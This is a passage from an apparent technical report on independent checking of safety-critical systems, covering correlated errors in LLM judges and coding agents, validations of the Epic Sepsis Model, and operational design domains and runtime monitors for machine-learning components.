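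Some of these apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the test instead. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions from a similar test that all 37 of its models had apparently answered wrong. In some cases where the models agreed, the test was flawed. The answer key is also a reference value, and an error in it makes correct models appear to share a fault.

Later results vary with the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

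*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether the work of AI agents met written criteria, and their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding. The models tended to err in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, tended to treat optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. However, even a 16 percent overlap can be higher than chance would produce. If two models each erred independently on a fifth of the items, both would be wrong on about 11 percent of the items that at least one got wrong.

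Shared errors also appear when models write programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

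Ron and colleagues still consider N-version programming useful, because a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Choosing a better single program would also have removed those failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the gain expected from independence. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The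 programs' failures coincided even more on boundary inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which are also the inputs that reveal a wrong limit.

Models are particularly poor at catching their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each answer. After allowing for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were, a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself.

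A different model can therefore add something, though how much is uncertain. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model. The experiment was small, and Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

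### What standards require and what checking costs

Standards mostly prescribe independence by specifying who may do the checking. IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, a judgement of whether a system achieves the safety it needs. The assessor must be further removed from the designers as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
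| 1 | Another person |
| 2 | Another person, or another department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | Another department, or another organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | Another organisation |

NASA also makes its checks financially independent. A separate programme verifies and validates the software of its most important missions, and NASA funds it separately from the projects it checks, so project managers cannot save money by cutting the checks. The outside monitoring of Milstar's rocket software lacked this protection.

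Separation of this kind does not reduce β if the checker relies on the same data or method. The students in 1986 worked in different places but still made some of the same mistakes. The Cambrian line's assessor and the Milstar contractor that tested with default values each worked for a separate company but still missed the fault. The β checklist in IEC 61508 comes closer to addressing this problem because it covers differences in technology, design and maintenance staff as well as separation.

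There is little evidence on what checks cost, and little of it compares that cost with what the checks find. At the Sydney hospital, each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, the required checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost around A$2.7 million a year, with no measurable reduction in errors. For N-version programming, Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared it with other ways of removing faults. That study, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, used eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused the programs' shared failures.

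An organisation can measure its checks by planting known errors and recording which checkers find each one, but estimating a low rate of shared misses requires planting many errors. If two checkers each miss one error in 100, a trial with 3,000 planted errors would produce about three shared misses with β at 10 percent, and most likely none if the checks were independent. A trial with 150 errors, like Song's, would be too small to distinguish the two cases at those miss rates, but it could still show whether the second checker finds errors the first misses.

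## A hospital sepsis alarm: a vendor's threshold tested by outsiders

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, so many American hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. One of the most common tools is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems. In 2021 researchers tested it at a hospital whose threshold was within Epic's recommended range and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The hospital had entered the threshold correctly, which left open the validation question of whether that threshold suited the hospital.

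### A score and a threshold

The first version of the model used logistic regression, which combines many measurements into one estimate of risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x terms come from the patient's record and include age, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. The b terms are fixed weights that Epic fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The first weight, b₀, sets the starting level of risk, so it partly reflects how common sepsis was at those three systems. Multiplying the result by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes.

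Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and left the choice to each hospital. A committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. Another hospital, which Aquino described in the magazine CAP Today in 2019, used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. When a patient reached the threshold at that hospital, a pop-up told the clinician to order treatment or record why it was unnecessary.

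About 170 Epic customers were using the model by 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The Michigan researchers described their study as the first independent validation. An Epic employee co-authored an earlier evaluation in Colorado.

### The Michigan results

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. It first measured how well the score separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic and its partners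 had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but what staff experience does. Wong and colleagues give enough figures to reconstruct the results at a threshold of 6:

| Hospital stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

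Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that correctly identify sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12 percent.

On a ward that treated 100 such patients, 18 would trigger an alert. Two of them would develop sepsis and 16 would not. Another four or five patients would develop sepsis without an alert. With so many false alarms, staff would be tempted to dismiss the next alert unread. If they re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

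An alert is most useful when clinicians have not already acted. Of the 843 septic patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment might have started sooner. About 60 percent of the 1,709 patients the model missed did get antibiotics in time. The model therefore flagged about 39 percent of the septic patients whom clinicians treated promptly, but only 21 percent of those they did not. As with the paired checkers in the previous section, the model and the clinicians tended to miss the same cases.

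### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. It said each health system had to find its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. Epic also argued that the 183 patients showed the model's value, since staff might otherwise have missed them.

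Epic was right that no single threshold suits every user, but Michigan used 6 for its alerts, and 6 was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33 percent, because every patient who reaches a higher score has also reached 6. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUC either.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria from two federal agencies, partly combined with diagnostic codes. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Every accuracy figure depends on the definition of sepsis, which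 works like a reference value.

### Why the same threshold behaves differently elsewhere

The model performed better in the Colorado evaluation. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, studied 8,206 stays at five hospitals, using billing codes to identify sepsis. At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66 percent and a positive predictive value of 44 percent. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used.

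Much of the difference in positive predictive value comes from how common sepsis was. It occurred in 18 percent of the Colorado stays and 7 percent of the Michigan ones. The relationship is:

positive predictive value = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here s is the sensitivity, p is the share of patients who develop sepsis, and f is the share of other patients who trigger a false alarm. The Colorado figures imply that f was about 19 percent. If s and f had stayed the same at Michigan's lower rate of sepsis, the model's positive predictive value would have been 20 percent instead of 44 percent.

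In the formula, s and f also change from place to place, so the model doesn't necessarily work better where sepsis is more common. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model predicted sepsis less accurately where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that very sick patients may look septic for other reasons.

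A threshold can also become unsuitable for the hospital that chose it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a threshold of 6 as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent within weeks, and total alerts rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The software had not changed, but hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, but Michigan's nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

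The local habits of doctors matter because the model uses the drugs they order. A doctor who suspects sepsis may prescribe antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria, and the prescription then contributes to the score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this flattered the model. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan and removed the later predictions in steps:

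| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also made before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess suspected sepsis. Before any of these orders, the model did no better than chance. Some of the drop reflects how little data a record contains early in a stay. A simple model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. The Colorado study had found a similar delay, with patients reaching the threshold a median of seven hours after their first lactate test. An alarm that depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis is a poor independent check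 for cases they have missed.

Results at other hospitals were sometimes worse than Michigan's. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that a threshold of 6 gave a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a positive predictive value of 7.6 percent at two county emergency departments in Texas. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

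Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the fixed weights with an ensemble of decision trees that Epic's customers can train on their own patient data, and it adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of organ failure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported Epic's statement that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use.

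The best evidence on the new version comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had trained the model locally. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the score at each site that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Positive predictive value | AUC |
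|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 0.92 |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. It also did much better than the first when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the new alerts were already in use and could have prompted the orders that helped to define a case.

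Local training made the model more accurate, but the same score still meant different things at different hospitals, so thresholds could not be shared between them. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, and a threshold of 14 at Emory would have produced more false alarms.

Some patients also have no usable score. Epic advises against relying on the model in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how fast they can run one. The researchers therefore excluded 30 percent of septic patients at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory.

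False alarms remain common. Staff at the four systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found six false alerts for each correct one at a threshold of 25. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers evaluated the model by patient but 0.62 when they evaluated each prediction separately. The second figure better reflects the situation of a nurse who has to act on the current score without knowing how high it will go.

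By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version to predict sepsis in real time. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Testing the alarm locally

A hospital can test the model before anyone acts on its scores, either by calculating scores for past patients or by running it in the background without showing alerts. NewYork-Presbyterian took the first approach while it was considering whether to use Epic's scores for alerts. The 2026 study used scores for 85,160 past encounters at eight hospitals. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, which describes the study, argues that a threshold should also depend on how many patients staff have time to assess. If a team can assess ten patients in a shift, a threshold that flags 30 leaves it to chance which ten they assess.

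The test needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. A hospital would need about 5,800 encounters to reach that number at Oregon's rate of sepsis, and more than 20,000 at MetroHealth's. A small hospital might take years to collect them, and its patients could change in the meantime. It could use results from similar hospitals, but it would need to know what makes a hospital similar, which is part of defining an operational design domain.

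The choice of sepsis definition also affects the results of local tests. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that the second version's measured performance varied with the definition. A hospital that tests the model only against Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it, may therefore get a more favorable result than one that also has doctors review a sample of records.

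### US disclosure rules in 2026

ONC, the federal office that certifies medical records software in the United States, required developers under its HTI-1 rule to tell users about the predictive tools in certified software, including their intended use, known risks and maintenance, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the final rule. California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this information, called a "model card", to a nutrition label. The rule did not require an outsider to test the tool. A card for the first sepsis model might only have repeated Epic's accuracy figures. But if it had listed antibiotics among the inputs and billing codes as the definition of sepsis, a careful buyer would have had two reasons to run a local test.

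ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both the model card requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It takes effect on 28 December, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027. On its *HTI-5 Final Rule* web page, ONC presents the changes as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy these tools, had asked ONC to keep the existing requirements for them, as TechTarget reported in *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

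Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Hospitals that want to know how a vendor trained and tested its model will increasingly have to require that disclosure in the contract.

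## Stating operating limits for machine-learning components

A machine-learning model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, even if the software hasn't changed. Its users therefore need to know under what conditions they can rely on it. Engineers specify these conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), an operating limit with many parts.

### Limits for a weld inspector

Operators at Renault inspect the weld seams on car bodies because a bad weld can endanger the people in the car. Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a competition held in 2025, asked entrants for a model that would classify photographed welds as sound, defective or unknown and leave operators fewer to inspect. The model's operational design domain (ODD) set limits on the brightness of the image and the rotation and position of the weld. Outside those limits, the model was supposed to output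 "unknown" so that an operator would look at the weld.

Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets a penalty of 3,000 for passing a defective weld, compared with 41 for calling it "unknown" and 20 for calling a sound weld "unknown". With these penalties, a model should pass a weld only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7 percent.

The ranges in the organisers' robustness tests did not match the ODD:

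| Condition | Limit in the ODD | Range in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 lumens | Until the weld is too dark or too bright to see |
| Rotation | 10° either way | 30° either way |
| Shift | 5 mm (about 100 pixels) | Up to 20 pixels along each axis |
| Blur | Variable, with no figure | Until the weld is no longer visible |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) cites this ODD as a simple example, with limits of 30 degrees of rotation either way and a 5 mm shift. It appears to combine the rotation from the tests with the shift from the ODD. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's later *Renault Welding inspection* still gives 10 degrees, so that is probably the intended rotation limit.

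A model that answered "unknown" beyond 10 degrees, as the ODD required, would probably have lost marks in the rotation test. The shift test, by contrast, moved the image only 20 pixels along each axis, a total shift of about 1.4 mm, so a model could pass without being tested on most of the permitted 5 mm.

The brightness limit is also less precise than it looks. Lumens measure the light a source gives off, while the competition's data recorded each image's luminosity as a percentage. The organisers explained in Confiance AI's *FAQ* that the real boundary was the point where a person could no longer see the weld. When an entrant sent them a dark image and asked which side of the boundary it was on, they called it ambiguous.

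### From cars to aircraft and trains

The ODD began as a way to describe automated driving. A car that can safely drive itself on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its developer states the roads, weather and times of day it can handle. The standards body SAE International included the term in its definitions for automated vehicles.

EASA adapted the ODD for machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition of an ODD as the conditions in which an AI/ML constituent is designed to work as intended, including restrictions on environment, place and time of day. An AI/ML constituent is the package of hardware and software that contains the model.

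In a 2024 concept paper, EASA distinguishes the ODD of this package from the operational domain of the whole system. For a landing aid, the operational domain might specify the permitted airports and weather, and the ODD might also describe the images the camera sends to the model. Engineers have to translate one into the other, and the two boundaries do not always match.

EASA also said that it would at first accept models trained on labelled examples only in aircraft software below the two most critical levels, A and B. EASA is still developing its rules. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026).

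A German rail specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, followed in May 2025 and defines an ODD in much the same way. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, say that railways do not yet use AI in safety-critical functions. They write that developers typically aim for a model accuracy of 80 to 99 percent, far below what the safety integrity levels require.

### Landing with a camera

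Dario and colleagues studied a vision system that helps an aircraft land. A camera photographs the ground ahead, a model draws a box around the runway, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. The ODD starts with six measurable quantities:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° downwards |
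| Lateral path angle | 4° either way |
| Roll | 10° either way |
| Pitch | Level to 8° nose down |
| Yaw | 10° either way |

Together these ranges form a cone-shaped region of normal approaches. The ODD also requires standard runway markings, a full view of the runway, clear daylight, and only one runway whose cone contains the aircraft.

The researchers compared 12,212 synthetic training images from a public dataset with the cone, and only 64 percent were inside it. They removed the rest, trained a small object-detection model, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2 percent of them. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together, so some of the wrong answers were near misses. The experiment was a demonstration, and a larger model might do better.

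The test images outside the cone explain little of the error rate. The published figures imply that the model was wrong on 19.6 percent of the images inside the cone and 22.4 percent of those outside it. The cone describes where the aircraft is and which way it points, but the model works from pixels. It might, for example, have learned to find runways by the contrast between dark asphalt and green grass. It could then fail on a desert runway that meets every condition in the ODD.

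Engineers cannot simply add "green grass" to the list, because they do not know what the model relies on. In conventional software, they specify the behaviour and then program it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) points out that with machine learning, an algorithm infers the behaviour from data. Engineers often choose machine learning because nobody can write down rules for the task, such as identifying a runway in every photograph. According to Dario and colleagues, the same difficulty makes the model's ODD hard to specify.

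### Deriving the domain from data

Operating limits stated as separate ranges permit every combination of values within those ranges, including dangerous ones. For example, a car may be able to drive fast and to turn tightly, but not both at once. Calculating the operating domain from recorded operating conditions can capture such relationships even if no expert has described them.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as an anchor point. Around it they place a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single variable x, an anchor at xᵢ and a kernel of width w:

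aᵢ = exp[−(x − xᵢ)² / 2w²]

They then combine the values from all the anchors into one affinity, which measures how well a condition fits the recorded data:

affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Suppose the data contain approaches at 1.0 and 1.2 nautical miles, and the width is 0.1. At 1.1 miles each anchor contributes 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. At 1.5 miles it is about 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 therefore puts 1.1 miles inside the domain and 1.5 miles outside it.

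Engineers set the threshold using held-out data. They decide what share of acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude and calibrate the threshold to match. They can also supply conditions known to be outside the domain. If one of these has too high an affinity, the algorithm shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats this until every such condition is excluded.

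Christensen and colleagues report validating the method on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the calculated region approaches the true one in volume. The method produces the same domain from the same data in any order, so an outside reviewer can reproduce the calculation.

The method can use only recorded variables, so if the records do not mention haze, the domain cannot exclude it. Someone also has to decide which records count as acceptable, and a wrong decision becomes part of the domain. The region shows where the data came from, which is not necessarily where the model works. A region drawn around the landing model's training positions would include many images that the model gets wrong.

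### Modelling the domain as a probability distribution

The definition of a domain can also include how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows why with a model that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Both testers worked correctly, but neither used the mix of animals that the customer would encounter. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent.

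Wiesbrock's main example is a train that drives itself and must detect obstacles. The method has four steps:

1. List what can occur, such as types of track, signals, weather, vehicles and people.
2. Divide each property into classes, such as gentle and sharp curves.
3. Estimate how common each class is and how the classes depend on each other. High-speed lines, for instance, have no tight curves.
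4. Let an algorithm calculate the probability of each combination, then draw test cases at random in those proportions.

In the third step, the modeller supplies only the overall frequency of each class and a simple description of the dependencies, because a full table of conditional probabilities would be too large to maintain. Testers can also use the model to reweight existing results from an unrepresentative set of cases, provided that the set includes every combination that matters.

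Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models gave better results than choosing combinations systematically without regard to frequency. The report on the train example shows how to build a model, but it is hard to know when the model is detailed enough. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically. If the frequencies are wrong, the test will also be unrepresentative, however many cases it contains.

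### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent and representative. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, and after 3,000 trials, below about 0.1 percent. To support a claim that a train detects 99.9999 percent of people on the track, testers would need about three million cases without a miss.

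For the highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give a tolerable rate of less than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one train.

A test that requires zero failures can also reject a system that meets the limit. If the limit is 0.1 percent and the true failure rate is half that, the system will fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 78 percent of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for tests that allow some failures. Under this formula, a test needs about 31,500 trials to keep the risks of rejecting this system and of accepting one at the limit at 5 percent each.

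The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 1 percent of landings take place in haze, 3,000 representative trials will include about 30 hazy ones. With no failures, the overall failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but the rate in haze could still be as high as 10 percent. If the test includes no haze, it provides no bound for haze.

An average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets a limit of one in 100 million, even though the miss rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. The tester has to apply the limit to each group separately, with a full set of trials for each.

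Trials must also be independent. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided their data for training and validation, because images of the same runway are very similar. For the same reason, their 2,212 test images are not 2,212 independent trials of the model's performance on new runways. The images covered only 79 runways, so even a perfect result would not have ruled out the model failing on about 4 percent of new ones.

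### Monitors that watch the model in use

Testing takes place before anyone relies on the system. A runtime monitor checks each input or answer during use and can reject it, so that a pilot or another system takes over. Dario and colleagues added three monitors to the landing model.

The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six ranges of the cone. It needs other sensors, such as satellite navigation, so it is independent of the camera. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify. It could not check for fog or darkness in this experiment because the dataset had no information on weather or lighting.

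A second monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs by measuring four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It learns the usual range of each property from the training images and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme.

The output monitor examines the values the model calculates just before it gives its answer. During training, the researchers recorded these values for correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew a boundary around each group. In use, the monitor rejects any detection whose values are outside every boundary.

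The following figures, calculated from the published results, cover the 2,212 ordinary test images:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Wrong answers accepted (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Output | 10.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

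The researchers emphasise that the three monitors together removed about half of the wrong answers, but the monitors also rejected correct answers on 31.1 percent of all images. Rejecting the same share of images at random, 40.8 percent, would have reduced wrong answers from 20.2 to 12.0 percent of all images, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. More than one in six of the remaining answers was still wrong. The output monitor was the most selective, since about 38 percent of the images it rejected had wrong answers.

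The results changed when the researchers degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected every image with medium or severe defocus blur, but it was much weaker against blur that resembles frosted glass. At medium severity, the model was wrong on 38.6 percent of the frosted-glass images, and the monitor let most of the errors through.

Under severe noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and the output monitor caught only about one in 17 of these errors. The output monitor relies on the model's calculations, so noise that causes an error in the model can also cause the monitor to miss it. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs does not use those calculations, and it rejected every image with severe noise.

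Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems. However, the monitors judged each image separately, while an aircraft takes many images during an approach. A system that combined the images might reject fewer good answers, but errors that persist from one image to the next would remain.

### Who can verify a domain

Checking whether the training data match the stated ODD is the easiest part to give to an outsider. Dario and colleagues checked a published dataset this way and found that more than a third of the images were outside the cone. They needed only the position and attitude recorded for each image, not the model.

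The company that will use the system is better placed to check whether the operational design domain (ODD) matches real operations. An airline knows which airports it serves and in what weather, and a railway knows how often people walk on its tracks. Wiesbrock suggests that the requirements should include the customer's view of these frequencies. Testers who work separately from the developers can then draw their own test cases and test the finished system without knowing how it works inside.

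Independent testers also need test data from a different source than the training data. In the landing experiment, both sets of images came from Google Earth Studio, a tool that produces synthetic aerial views. If the tool draws runway markings more clearly than a real camera shows them, the model will do well in the test but badly in flight. The dataset also included real footage, which would not contain the tool's errors, but the researchers left it out because they had trained the model only on synthetic images.

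Regulators can demand evidence but may lack the data or skills to reproduce it. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for and how they chose and labelled their data. It also advises each authority to decide what it can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

None of these checks can show that the list of conditions is complete. A tester who draws cases from the developer's ODD will not test a condition that the developer forgot. Records from real operations, including cases where the model or its monitors failed, are more likely to reveal a missing condition.

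### Extending the idea to general AI systems

Some researchers want ODDs for all kinds of AI. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that all AI applications would benefit from the requirements developed for automated vehicles. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) makes a more detailed proposal that covers general-purpose models such as GPT-3.

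Khlaaf's ODD for such a system has five categories: the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the characteristics protected by discrimination law, and the assets at risk. A company would assess the risks of each intended use separately. It would estimate each hazard's severity and likelihood and combine them into a risk index.

Khlaaf bases the argument on a comparison with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody tries to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf considers it equally unproductive to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. Such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to determine whether it is safe in general, but a company can ask whether it is safe for summarising medical records in one hospital.

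One objection is that the likelihoods are largely guesswork. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating them is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In one example, Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as "occasional". That category runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so an assessor could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 without changing the rating.

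Categories such as "law" or "human health" are also much harder to monitor than a roll angle. A user can move from a permitted subject to a forbidden one within a sentence, and software meant to detect this may itself be a language model with similar weaknesses. Setting a boundary for brightness was difficult in the weld competition, and brightness is far simpler than the subject of a conversation.

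Khlaaf's proposal also depends on someone controlling how the model is used, so it suits an organisation that deploys a model for a defined purpose better than a developer that releases one for general use. A hospital that installs a model for one task can restrict the inputs, test the model on representative cases and send doubtful cases to staff. A developer that offers a model to the public has much less control, which is one reason to set capability thresholds, based on what a model can do, as well as limits on its use.

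## Capability limits for general-purpose AI models and who checks them

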